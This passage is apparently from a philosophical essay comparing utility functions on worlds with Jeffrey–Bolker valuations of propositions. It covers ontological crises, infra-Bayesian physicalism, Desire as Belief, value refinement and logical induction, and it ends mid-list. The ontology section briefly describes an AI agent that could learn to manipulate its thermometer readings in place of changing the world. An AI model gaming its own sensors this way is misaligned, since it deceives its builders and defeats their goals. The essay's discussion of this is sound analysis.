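Hoyrup and colleagues also discuss when a program can recover the function. It is enough if the program can also compute a norm, which measures the function's overall size. In the dial example, the average of the squared utilities would do. The agent can never work out from her desirabilities alone how much her utilities vary within the intervals she has considered. But she can calculate her average utilities over finer and finer intervals, square them, and compare the average of these squares with the average of the squared utilities. When the two are close, her utilities vary little within the intervals, so her averages approximate them well.

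Advocates of reductive utility may not be satisfied with accuracy on average, because they want to evaluate particular worlds. The program for the button is wrong by 20 in a world where the first press comes after the program has stopped checking. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, make a similar complaint about using this standard in statistics, where people want answers for the particular values they have observed.

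Their own results concern learning from evidence. They construct two computable random quantities, each between 0 and 1, such that no program can compute the probabilities for one given the exact value of the other, because these conditional probabilities encode which programs halt. So even if an agent's initial beliefs are computable, her beliefs after learning an exact measurement may not be.

This is a problem for an agent who learns exact physical quantities, but less so for Jeffrey's. If she can compute the probabilities of "A" and "A and B", and "A" has a positive probability, she can compute the probability of B given A by dividing the second by the first. In Bolker's algebra, exact values of a continuous quantity aren't separate propositions, so she conditions only on ranges of values. Ackerman and colleagues also prove that conditional probabilities become computable if the measurement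 is affected by independent random noise with a sufficiently well-behaved distribution. Real measurements often have such noise. But someone who believes in complete worlds can also restrict evidence to what instruments can detect, so the result doesn't count against utility functions on worlds. Restricting evidence doesn't help with Kosoy's machine, since the probability that the machine ever presses the button is uncomputable before the agent has any evidence.

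Even a computable value may take far too long to compute. With finitely many possibilities, conditional probabilities are always computable in principle, but if standard assumptions in cryptography are correct, some are infeasible to compute in practice. For example, it can be easy to scramble a string of digits but very hard to work out which strings could have produced a given result. One commenter suggested requiring agents to compute their valuations efficiently, and Demski agreed. This requirement is much stricter than the third tenet, and replacing worlds with propositions does not by itself satisfy it.

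## Values when the world-picture or the values themselves are unsettled

Every theorem so far applies to a fixed set of worlds or a fixed algebra of propositions. But people give up old theories of what the universe is made of, and they change their minds about what matters. Demski thinks both kinds of change are easier to understand if value attaches to propositions.

### A utility function without a domain

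Suppose we build an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its utility function takes the movements of atoms as input. The agent then replaces classical physics with quantum mechanics, in which atoms aren't fundamental and have no exact positions and velocities. The function hasn't changed, but the agent no longer has anything to put into it. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of entities and properties it uses to describe the world.

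An agent could avoid such crises by caring only about its own observations, because its thermometer gives readings whatever the true physics is. De Blanc rejects this solution because people who build an agent usually want it to change the world. The agent's readings are only a proxy for those changes, and it might learn to manipulate the readings.

He proposes translating the old utility function instead. A map φ gives, for each state x in the new ontology, a probability for each old state s that x might correspond to. The new utility is then an average of old ones:

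U₁(x) = Σ φ(s given x)·U₀(s).

To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one from the new ontology to the old and one back. If we translate a new state into the old ontology, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate that prediction back, we should get something close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match. A program searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

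In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five locations. The best maps from ten runs of the program match the new ends to the old ends, and the locations next to them to their old counterparts. The new middle location corresponds to the old second and third locations with a probability of about one half each. The right end therefore has a utility of 1 and every other location 0, as we would expect. If the agent had instead valued the four old locations at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new middle location would be worth about 1.5.

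De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states and is too slow for large ones. It also has a problem with values about unobservable things. Suppose an agent wants a coin sealed in a box forever to show heads, and nothing the agent can do or see depends on the coin. A map that swaps heads and tails then fits as well as one that doesn't, because de Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on how we label their states.

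### Do propositions survive better?

Jeffrey's agent seems to be in a better position. Suppose she values the proposition that people are well. When she learns quantum mechanics, her algebra gains propositions about wave functions, but it still contains the one she values. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski gives tables and chairs the same status as quarks, because an agent infers all of them from experience. She doesn't have to define her values in terms of either kind of object.

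However, a proposition needs a language, and a change of ontology can remove words as well as add them. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) gives the example of someone who no longer thinks that "soul" is a meaningful concept but says she still values people's souls. Most of us would call this irrational. Suppose a widower used to care that his wife's soul was at peace. If he becomes certain that there are no souls, the proposition that her soul is at peace has probability zero, so Bolker's algebra equates it with the contradiction and it has no desirability. If he decides that the word "soul" never meant anything, he no longer has a proposition. The desirability rule doesn't determine in either case whether he should care about something else instead, such as keeping her memory alive.

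Kosoy makes a similar criticism in her review of Demski's post. She agrees that ontology is a real problem for reductive utility, but thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker framework offers at best a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent constructs propositions and how it revises their desirabilities as it learns. Bolker's theorem does neither, because it takes the algebra as given.

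Philosophers have made some progress on the easier case, called awareness growth, in which an agent gains propositions. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) summarize two proposals. Bradley's (2017) lets an agent split propositions she already has or add possibilities she had never considered. In both cases, her earlier propositions keep their relative probabilities. For example, suppose a doctor thinks a patient has either flu (60 per cent) or a cold (40 per cent). If she then hears of a new virus and gives it 10 per cent, flu should fall to 54 per cent and a cold to 36, which keeps the ratio at three to two.

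Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson proposed in 2021 that an agent should also not expect growing awareness to change her preferences. But the doctor cannot work out from either proposal how bad the new virus would be, and neither helps the widower, who has lost a concept rather than gained one.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* suggests that a new theory about what things are made of should, by default, leave our values as they were, just as heliocentric astronomy explained the same sunrises people had always seen. This is sensible advice for someone who learns that water consists of molecules, but it is less useful to the widower, whose new theory has nothing that plays the role of a soul. The principle also doesn't favour propositions over worlds, since someone with a utility function on worlds can follow it by choosing a suitable translation.

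### Utility for everyday things

In a comment, Kosoy proposed defining utility on the universe as described in "macroscopic", or everyday, terms, with physics filling in the details later. If an agent cares about people, for example, its utility function includes a model of what a person is, with many adjustable parameters and perhaps a fuzzy boundary.

Suppose an agent's everyday states specify only how many people in a village are healthy, and its utility is that number. A theory of cells and molecules has far more states, but each must determine how many people are healthy. If chemistry replaces an older theory, its molecular states also determine this number, so the utility function doesn't change. De Blanc's agent has to look for a translation after its ontology breaks down, whereas Kosoy's agent considers only theories that already have one. Kosoy's version keeps the second tenet of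 reductive utility, a function on worlds, but its worlds aren't microscopic.

Kosoy's agent doesn't assign a probability to every microscopic possibility, and where it has no probabilities, it guards against the worst case. Demski asked whether such an agent would fear that any unusual experiment might destroy the world. Kosoy replied that the agent has probabilities for many specific theories that fill in the details, so it isn't completely ignorant. Demski also asked what a utility function would apply to if people value beautiful things whether or not anyone sees them. Kosoy found this preference ill-defined because it depends on what counts as a thing and what it means for one to exist. She could make sense of valuing wild nature, and asked for an example as simple as an agent that wants as many diamonds as possible.

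Her objection to beauty seems too strong, since people can want something before they can say exactly what it is. But her main reply succeeds against the claim that a change in physical theory must destroy a utility function, as long as the agent keeps its everyday concepts. Jeffrey's agent needs to keep them too. If those concepts include souls, neither agent has a ready answer.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

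The rule that translates physical states into everyday ones creates another problem. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel consider an agent that wants paperclips. Once a hypothesis includes a rule for finding paperclips among quantum fields, it takes little extra complexity to add that a fundamental constant of physics will double if all the paperclips are red. An agent that favours simple hypotheses would then have to take this absurd one fairly seriously.

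Kosoy and Appel avoid the rule by attaching value to computations. A program gives the same output whatever the universe is made of, so a utility function on programs and their outputs stays defined when the agent's theory of physics changes. An agent that wants diamonds, for example, cares whether the universe runs computations that simulate the physics of diamonds.

The agent must therefore work out which programs the universe is running. Roughly, a computation is running if the physical facts are compatible with only one result. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) explains the idea with 7 × 9. If someone enters this into a working calculator, the display depends on the answer, so the physical facts allow only one answer. They would allow any answer if nothing anywhere depended on it.

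The mathematical tool for this is the bridge transform. It starts with the agent's beliefs about how physical events depend on the results of programs. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. Whatever the output, the lamp is on with probability at least 0.2 and off with probability at least 0.1. These add up to an overlap of 0.3 that doesn't depend on the program, so the probability that the universe isn't running it is at most 0.3. If the lamp behaved the same way for both outputs, the overlap would be 1 and the agent would have no evidence that the program was running.

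This theory needs more than ordinary probabilities because, according to Kosoy, an agent with a single probability distribution would have to conclude that practically every program is always running. She and Appel therefore use infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent has a set of probability distributions and chooses the policy whose expected result is best in the worst case. In episode 14 of the podcast *AXRP* (2022), Kosoy said that they had developed it to analyse learning when the agent's hypotheses might not include its real environment. Their theory thus keeps a utility function but replaces the ordinary expected value used in expected utility theory with a worst-case one.

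A stranger drawback is that the bridge transform limits what an agent can value. It can establish that the universe is running a program, but never that the universe isn't running it, because a closer look at the physical details might reveal something that depends on the program. As a result, the only utility functions that make a difference are those on which running more computations never makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. It implies that for a selfish agent, death is the worst possible outcome and extra copies of itself can do no harm. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about. The principle rules out a view many people hold, that a universe full of torture would be worse than an empty one.

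Kosoy and Appel admit the principle is odd and offer several responses. The one they find most plausible is that perfect physicalists must obey it but humans aren't perfect physicalists. Another is that nobody can be certain death is the end, so a person who seems to prefer death to torture may be giving some probability to an afterlife. They also consider accepting the consequences. None of these responses seems satisfactory, because preferring an empty universe to one full of torture doesn't depend on confusion about physics or on hopes of an afterlife.

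Kosoy and Appel's remaining suggestion is that something is wrong with the mathematics. They mention a simple repair: keep only the possibilities in which the universe runs as little as the evidence allows. They expected this to spoil the theory's ability to handle more detailed descriptions of the same world. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* develops a repair of this kind, a "conservative" bridge transform that doesn't impose the monotonicity principle. Any such repair has to answer their worry, because an agent needs to handle more detailed descriptions when its understanding of physics improves.

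Even with the principle, the theory shows that a utility function can survive a change of physics, but it doesn't determine what the widower should value. If he had valued computations that he identified with souls, he would find that the universe seemed to run none of them.

### Reconciling several world-pictures

Demski replies to Kosoy that people switch between several sets of everyday concepts when they apply their values. He caricatures two of these. In classical economics, only individuals matter, each cares only about their own pleasure, and market prices determine how to weigh one person's pleasure against another's. In what he calls the hippie ontology, people and things have good or bad energy, and people can be on the same wavelength.

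Suppose someone finds some truth in two pictures of the world and has to decide whether to sell a family home. One picture draws her attention to the price and what each relative would gain from it, and the other to the atmosphere of the house. She can't combine them by giving each a probability and averaging, because she isn't wondering which is true. She also can't keep only what they have in common, because they are mostly about different things. Demski thinks she has philosophical work to do, and that such work may never end. She may therefore never be able to write down her values as a function of one final list of entities.

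Kosoy replied that this confuses the preferences an ideal agent could have with those humans have. Humans are only partly coherent, and she sees no reason why mathematics should tell us how to reconcile economists with hippies. She would describe people as having preferences that change over time. An AI system that serves them would have to learn how these preferences change rather than derive it from principles of rationality.

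Both positions allow the seller to have coherent attitudes at any given time. If those attitudes are also bounded, some utility function on worlds fits them, though a different one may fit after she reflects more. Demski's argument therefore doesn't show that she lacks a utility function today, but it counts against the idea that her reflection is a search for a function she has had all along. Kosoy allows human preferences to change, so she doesn't need that idea for humans, and the two disagree less on this point than it first appears. They still disagree about whether a theory of rationality should cover the change itself. Demski thinks it should, and his model is logical induction, a method of revising probabilities that never reaches a final answer.

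### Can value be uncertain in a settled world?

Reductive utility cannot represent someone who knows every physical fact about fish but still wonders how much their suffering matters. One natural description is that she has beliefs about what is good and wants things to the degree that she believes they are good.

David Lewis argued in two papers, from 1988 and 1996, that this description conflicts with decision theory. Suppose goodness has only two levels, worth 1 and 0. Let A be the proposition that a woman goes to a concert, and G the proposition that going is good. The view Lewis attacked, which he called Desire as Belief, says that

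V(A) = P(G).

His later argument assumes Invariance, the premise that learning A doesn't change V(A). This seems reasonable, because V(A) is the average value of the ways A could be true, weighted by their probabilities given A. Learning A doesn't change those probabilities, so the average should stay the same too.

Now suppose she learns that she will go. By Desire as Belief, V(A) becomes her new probability for G, which is P(G given A). By Invariance, V(A) hasn't changed, so P(G given A) must equal P(G). Her decision to go can therefore never be evidence about whether going is good. This would be harmless if it held only for some agents, but it has to hold for every rational agent, whatever she has learned before.

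Desire as Belief conflicts with Invariance, as an example shows. Suppose someone may go to a concert. Let A be the proposition that she goes and G the proposition that the concert is good. A and G are independent and each has a probability of 1/2, so the four combinations of going or staying and good or bad have probabilities of 1/4 each. A reliable friend tells her that she won't both stay at home and miss a bad concert. Three combinations remain, with probabilities of 1/3 each. G is true in two of them, so P(G) is 2/3 and Desire as Belief gives V(A) = 2/3. If she then learns that she will go, two combinations remain and the concert is good in only one, so P(G) falls to 1/2. Desire as Belief requires V(A) to fall to 1/2 as well, but Invariance requires V(A) to stay the same when she learns A.

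In 2016, Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson attacked the premise by pointing out that Invariance is inconsistent with the standard version of Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis was using. In this theory, once the woman is certain that she will go to the concert, "I go" is no more news to her than a tautology, so its desirability is 0. Learning a proposition therefore changes its desirability unless it was already 0.

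Lewis's defenders can answer that only the zero point has moved. If we keep the utilities of worlds fixed and don't reset the scale, Invariance holds, as it did for the agent who learned that her first toss was heads. This is a fair reply for anyone who starts from worlds. For Jeffrey, however, desirability is the value of a proposition as news, so a proposition the agent already knows has zero desirability.

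Giving up Invariance doesn't rescue the simplest form of Desire as Belief. That form makes V(A) a probability, so neither V(A) nor V(not A) can be negative. But in Jeffrey's theory their weighted average is 0, so both must be 0 and the agent can't want anything. Bradley and Stefánsson rejected every version with only two levels of goodness, but found that versions with many levels can be consistent, provided the meaning of "A is good to degree x" can change with the agent's beliefs.

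A change of meaning could help in the concert example. Before the friend speaks, G is true in half of the cases where the woman stays at home, and afterwards it is true in all of them. If "going is good" came to express a different proposition, true in only half of the remaining cases where she stays at home, its probability would be 1/2 whether or not she learned that she was going. Bradley and Stefánsson think such changes are plausible for independent reasons, though the changes make a belief about goodness quite unlike a belief about the weather.

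Huw Price had already suggested a simpler repair in 1989, replacing P(G) with P(G given A). In the example, P(G given A) is 1/2 both before and after the woman learns that she will go. The repair seems sufficient for someone who only wants to represent uncertainty about value. Suppose the woman who wonders about fish thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that their suffering matters greatly. Draining a pond would have value −50 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If draining the pond is no evidence either way, its value for her is 0.2 · (−50) = −10.

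Her algebra then includes "the suffering of fish matters greatly" as a proposition. We can still construct worlds from the algebra, and each world settles this proposition, so fixing a world leaves no uncertainty about value. But two worlds may agree about every physical fact and disagree about fish. The claim is trivial if worlds include facts about value, and it rules out her state of mind if worlds are purely physical.

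Probabilities over possible worlds can't represent uncertainty about what the facts imply, as the example of the distant digit of pi showed. So a defender of physical worlds can't explain uncertainty about how much fish matter by replying that the physical facts may imply the answer and the agent hasn't worked it out.

### Refining values before acting

People are often unsure of their values in a more ordinary way, because they haven't thought enough about their options. In an example from London and Mohseni, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both want it. At first they think they can only divide it or fight over it. Then they consider what they want it for. The arborist wants to plant the seeds and the baker wants the rind for pastries, so both can have nearly everything they care about.

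London and Mohseni represent this as refining a proposition in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework. The act "divide the orange" splits into "divide it, with the seeds going to the arborist" and "divide it, with the seeds going to the baker". An entirely new act can also be represented as a refinement, in this case of the catch-all proposition "I do something I haven't thought of".

The arborist doesn't know in advance what she will find, so she has a probability distribution over possible results. Each result specifies the values u₁ and u₂ of the two more specific acts, and the probability q of the first given that one of them happens. London and Mohseni assume that her present value for the act equals the value she expects it to have after reflection:

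U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂].

They call this the Refinement Reflection Principle. It rules out thinking "I value this at 5, but I expect to value it more after I think about it". They also assume she gives some probability to u₁ and u₂ being different.

Their theorem is that if A is her best act, and reflecting does not itself make her worse off, she should expect her best option after reflection to be strictly better than A. Suppose she values dividing the orange at 5. She thinks there is an even chance that one of the two ways of dividing it will turn out to be worth 8 and the other 2, with each equally likely to be the better one, and an even chance that both will be worth 5. The average is 5 in either case. But after reflecting she can choose the better way, and the larger of two different numbers is always greater than their average. The expected value of her best option is therefore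 at least 0.5 · 8 + 0.5 · 5 = 6.5.

If reflection uses resources and each further step brings less than the one before, she should continue until the next step's expected gain is worth less than the resources it would use. London and Mohseni also consider two parties bargaining over an orange. If an even split would give each party half of what it wants, but they want completely different parts of the orange, then reflection that reveals this lets both get everything they want, doubling what each receives.

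The expected gain in the theorem depends on the agent being able to choose between the more specific acts. If she splits "picnic" into a dry picnic worth 10 and a wet one worth −6, she learns what makes picnics good, but she still can't choose the dry one.

London and Mohseni also make a slip in the set-up. Before stating the theorem, they define the value of an act as its probability multiplied by its utility, and measure the benefit of reflection by the change in the highest such product. This product is Bolker's ν, which is the wrong quantity for ranking acts. Suppose the arborist is 80 per cent sure that she will divide the orange, which has utility 5, so the product is 0.8 · 5 = 4. She then discovers two equally likely ways of dividing it, with utilities 8 and 2. Their products are 0.4 · 8 = 3.2 and 0.4 · 2 = 0.8. The highest product has fallen from 4 to 3.2, so reflection appears to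 have made her worse off, even though she has found a better option. The theorem and its proof rank acts by utility alone, so the slip doesn't affect them.

A footnote on uniqueness causes a subtler problem. It states that the agent's preferences determine her utilities up to a positive affine transformation, with her probabilities multiplied by a positive number to compensate. But probabilities must add up to 1, so that number can only be 1. Bolker's theorem allows much more freedom, because a proposition's new probability can depend on how desirable it is.

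This matters for the reflection principle. Suppose the arborist values dividing the orange at 5 because she thinks reflection is equally likely to raise its value to 8 or lower it to 2. Bolker's transformation with a = d = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.1 changes 5, 8 and 2 to about 3.33, 4.44 and 1.67. With even chances, the last two average 3.06 instead of 3.33, so she now seems to violate the principle. She satisfies it again if the probabilities of the higher and lower values, given that she divides the orange, change to 60 and 40 per cent. London and Mohseni keep her probabilities for the results of reflection in a separate space, where Bolker's transformation doesn't apply. The theorem is correct for any given probabilities and utilities, but a person's preferences among propositions may not determine whether she meets its conditions.

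London and Mohseni conclude that rational choice has two stages, "refine, then maximize", and that an agent should treat her utility function as a provisional hypothesis. But their model still allows her to have a final one. It starts with an ideal agent who has considered every refinement and has a utility for every proposition, and it gives the real agent a coarser part of the same algebra. Someone who believes in a utility function on worlds can accept all of this and describe reflection as learning more about that function. The model also covers only refinements that split propositions the agent already has, so it applies to the arborist but not to the widower.

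## Utility as an estimate with no function behind it

London and Mohseni's agent improves her values by reflecting, but an ideal version of her already has a utility for every proposition. Demski's own position, at the end of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, doesn't require this ideal. He suggests that a rational agent needs only estimates of how good things are, that these estimates need not approximate any utility function, and that the agent may revise them in any way that doesn't make it too easy to exploit.

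### Three ways to change one's mind

Suppose the woman planning a picnic values it at 10 if it stays dry and −6 if it rains, and thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of rain. The picnic is then worth 0.75 · 10 + 0.25 · (−6) = 6. She also thinks an ice-cream van is 80 per cent likely to come if it is dry and 40 per cent likely if it rains, which makes it 70 per cent likely overall.

In the textbook case, she learns something for certain and conditions on it. If she finds out that it will rain, she replaces her probability for each proposition A with P(A given rain). Her probability that the van will come is now 40 per cent, and the picnic is worth −6 to her if we keep the zero of her scale fixed.

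But suppose she only glances at the sky through a dirty window and comes away thinking that rain is 50 per cent likely. There may be no proposition that she has become certain of, so she has nothing to condition on. Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If an experience changes the probability of E to q, but doesn't change how likely she thinks other things are given E or given its negation, her new probability for any proposition A should be

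P_new(A) = q · P(A given E) + (1 − q) · P(A given not E).

The van's chance is now 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 60 per cent, and the picnic is worth 2. Conditioning is the special case where q is 1. Jeffrey used the name "radical probabilism" for the view that rational beliefs don't need a foundation of certainties. Demski used the name as the title of a post in August 2020.

She can also change her mind just by thinking. Suppose she read yesterday that each of the picnic's three hours has a 20 per cent chance of rain, independently of the others, and guessed that this made 25 per cent overall. Today she calculates it as 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. The picnic is now worth about 2.2, although she has learned nothing about the weather. Conditioning can't explain this change, because a probability function already gives every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1. Jeffrey's rule can record the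 change afterwards, but it takes the new probability as given.

Thinking can also change the values themselves. If she realizes that everyone could eat in the car, a wet picnic may seem less bad.

If all these changes are allowed, we need a way to tell reasonable revisions from arbitrary ones. The traditional test is whether someone could make a Dutch book against her, a set of bets that she finds acceptable but that together guarantee her a loss. A friend who had already done the sum could have bought a one-dollar bet on rain from her for 25 cents before she did it, then sold it back to her the next day for 49, making 24 cents whatever the weather.

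To be safe from every such scheme, she would have to know the result of every calculation in advance. Nobody can do this, so Demski requires only that she not be *too easy* to exploit.

### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes this requirement precise. Its method, which works like a stock market, assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises these probabilities every day.

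A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75 per cent. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction adds theorems to a list. For example, on day n the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

Each trader is a program that, on each day n, uses the prices so far to calculate how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. It must compute its strategy in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price never makes it switch abruptly from buying to selling.

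Traders' orders must vary continuously with price because some sentences are about the market itself. One example is a sentence that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. A share is worth a dollar if the price is below 50 cents, so traders should buy, and nothing otherwise, so they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there might be no price at which buying and selling balance. A trader whose orders vary continuously must pass through a price at which it does neither.

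We judge a trader by what its holdings would be worth under each way of assigning true or false to all the sentences without contradicting the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader can exploit this market by buying one share every day. If a proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked only five dollars by then. Every share turns out to be worth a dollar, so each further purchase brings a certain profit of 50 cents.

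A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can set prices that meet this condition. The program combines many traders into one, adds more each day, and looks for prices at which the combined trader can't expect to gain.

Traders can profit even from sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem, but neither A nor B has a proof. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents, for five dollars in total. Once the theorem is proved, at least one of the two sentences must be true, so the shares are together worth at least ten dollars. The market therefore has to avoid this kind of mispricing too, which matters for utility because some values may never be settled.

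### From probabilities to expectations

Utility is a quantity rather than a sentence, so the market also needs a way to price quantities. A logically uncertain variable is a formula that provably picks out exactly one number, even if nobody has worked out which number. Examples include the output of a very long computation and the number that is 1 if there are infinitely many twin primes and 0 if there aren't.

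For a variable X between 0 and 1, the expectation with precision k is

E(X) = (1/k) · [P(X > 0) + P(X > 1/k) + … + P(X > (k − 1)/k)].

With k = 4, prices of 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 give an expectation of 2.8/4 = 0.7. Garrabrant and colleagues increase k by one each day. For ordinary probabilities, the sum approaches the usual average as k grows. They choose this formula because the result always lies between 0 and 1, even on early days when the prices might give several different values of X a high probability at once. The method extends to any quantity with known upper and lower limits.

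### Shares in utility

Demski proposes treating utility as a variable of this kind, U. The agent does not need a formula for calculating U from a description of the world. Its traders buy and sell shares in U, and the price is the agent's current estimate of how good things will be.

A commenter asked how this could settle a disagreement between two traders about whether to pull a lever, since there may be no correct answer about utility as there is about whether a sentence is true. Demski replied that the traders can bet on U conditional on each action. Suppose shares in U trade at 60 cents conditional on the agent pulling the lever, and at 50 cents conditional on it not pulling the lever. The agent pulls the lever, so the bets conditional on pulling it stand and the other bets are refunded.

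The shares can also pay out gradually. If a good first day adds 1/2 to utility and a good second day adds 1/4, each share can pay 50 cents after a good first day and 25 cents after a good second one. In other cases, only part of U ever pays out, or none of it does. For example, perhaps no observation will ever settle how much fish suffering matters. Demski compares the price of such shares to that of collector's items, because it reflects only how much the traders value them.

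Traders can still profit from incoherent prices when the shares never pay out. Suppose a picnic is certain to happen and the chance of rain is 50 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the picnic is worth 0.9 if it is dry and 0.3 if it rains. A share that pays U only if it is dry should cost 0.5 · 0.9, or 45 cents, and one that pays U only if it rains should cost 15 cents. If an ordinary share in U costs 70 cents, a trader can sell one and buy the other two for 60 cents. These holdings cancel out whatever U is, even if nobody ever finds out, so the trader keeps 10 cents.

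A trader who could do this every day would exploit the market, so in the long run the price of U must match the average of 60 cents. Trading thus enforces Jeffrey's desirability rule. The price also has to settle down, because if it swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high.

However, trading doesn't determine where the price settles. Two markets could agree on every theorem and still put different values on the suffering of fish. This is reasonable if U represents an agent's preferences, but it leaves open where the preferences come from. Demski says this information comes in "somehow". It could include people's abstract judgements about what is good, and the market meanwhile makes everything as coherent as it can.

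Conditional bets create a more serious problem. If traders price U at 50 cents on the condition that the agent leaves the lever alone, when it would really be 80, the agent may keep pulling the lever. The bets conditional on leaving it alone are then always refunded, so nobody loses money on the mistake.

Prices for unlikely actions can also be badly wrong at first. A logical inductor calculates the probability of A given B by dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of B. If B is an action that the agent is almost sure not to take, its price is very low. If "A and B" costs 12 cents and B costs 1 cent, the probability of A given B would be 1,200 per cent, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap it at 100.

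In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) conclude that an agent can't simply maximize expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities, because it is hard to say what would happen if the agent acted differently. Occasionally choosing at random would help, since the agent would then try every action, but they don't think rationality should require this. Demski suggested that people could instead give the agent feedback about actions it didn't take.

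### Whether a function remains

Demski writes that in this framework "there isn't any need for a function any more". This is too strong if U is a logically uncertain variable as Garrabrant and colleagues define it. They prove that the prices of all sentences converge, and that the limiting prices form a probability distribution over worlds. Like the worlds built from Jeffrey's propositions, each of these worlds settles every sentence as true or false, including whether U is above 1/2, above 3/4 and so on. Each world therefore gives U a value, so U is a function on worlds, and the limiting estimate of U is the average of these values.

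But the agent doesn't consult this function, and it never reaches the limit at which its estimate becomes the function's average. If the axioms only require U to lie between 0 and 1, the function's output for each world is just a fact about value that the world already includes, as in the example of the woman who wonders about fish. Demski's position is therefore best understood as a claim about where the agent's estimates come from, and the framework supports that claim.

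### What logical induction guarantees

Logical inductors have many good properties in the long run. Suppose someone can quickly write down a sequence of theorems that are very hard to prove. The price of the nth theorem on day n approaches a dollar as n grows, even if its proof won't appear for centuries. If no efficient method predicts the digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

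The agent also comes to trust its future estimates, in that its expectation of a quantity approaches its current expectation of what it will later expect. London and Mohseni had to assume a similar principle for an agent who refines her values. Here the agent's trust follows because no efficient trader can exploit the market, but it holds only in the long run.

We can't infer from this how good the prices are on any given day. If we set every price to zero on day 23, the market would still be a logical inductor, because a single bad day can't give a trader unlimited gains. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory also provides no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" and say it isn't a method for making decisions.

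### Waiting forever

This gap matters for the button, which is worth 10 if the agent ever presses it and −10 if it never does. An agent with any doubt that it will press the button later presses it at once. If pressing on day t is instead worth 10 − 1/t, a steady doubt is still enough to make the agent press. If the agent always thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it will never press, waiting is worth less than 0.99 · 10 + 0.01 · (−10) = 9.8. Pressing on day 5 is worth 9.8, so the agent presses by then.

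Demski warns that an agent based on logical induction could wait forever if waiting has a real benefit. For example, suppose that pressing is worth 10 after a certain program has halted but 0 before then, and that never pressing is still worth −10. The program never halts, but the agent can't prove this from its axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the agent's probability that the program halts then can't fall to zero in the limit. Suppose it settles at 0.8. If the agent is sure that it would press once the program halted, waiting seems to be worth 0.8 · 10 + 0.2 · (−10) = 6, while pressing now is worth 0. So the agent waits every day, always expecting to press eventually, and ends up with −10.

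As the agent waits, it becomes almost certain that the program won't halt within a billion years, or within any other period it can calculate. But it can still be 80 per cent confident that the program will halt some day, because no number of days without a result contradicts this. Demski compares this to believing in nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number. The axioms of arithmetic don't rule such numbers out, so they don't rule out a program that halts after a nonstandard number of steps.

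Traders can't correct the mistake either. A trader could sell shares in "the program halts" at 80 cents every day, but it would owe a dollar on each share if the program halted. The theorems never rule out halting, so the trader's potential losses grow without limit, and the rule against exploitation doesn't prevent the mistake.

From the agent's own point of view, it has examined its future behaviour as well as it can and concluded that it will probably press the button. This reasoning is fallible but coherent. Someone who had built an AI system to press the button would still object, because the system would never press it. Demski counts this as an alignment problem, meaning a failure to make an AI system do what people want, and leaves open what kind of feedback could prevent it.

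In her review of Demski's post, Kosoy says she thinks Demski expects logical induction to fill the gaps in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, but that "the burden of proof is not met". Logical induction provides two of the things she asks for, a language for the agent's propositions and a way to revise the values assigned to them. She also wants theorems showing that the resulting agent behaves well. The known theorems are about the agent's estimates, and the button example shows that coherent estimates can lead to a terrible policy. Her criticism therefore seems right about decisions.

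### Learning which promises to trust

The theory that Demski later developed with Oesterheld and Conitzer does provide guarantees about decisions. In their model, an agent faces an endless series of choices. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then learns the actual reward. The model doesn't define rewards for the options the agent didn't pick, so there is no function from options to rewards for it to discover.

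The agent considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

- Its estimates are not higher than its actual rewards, on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it by following its recommendations. The rewards in these tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

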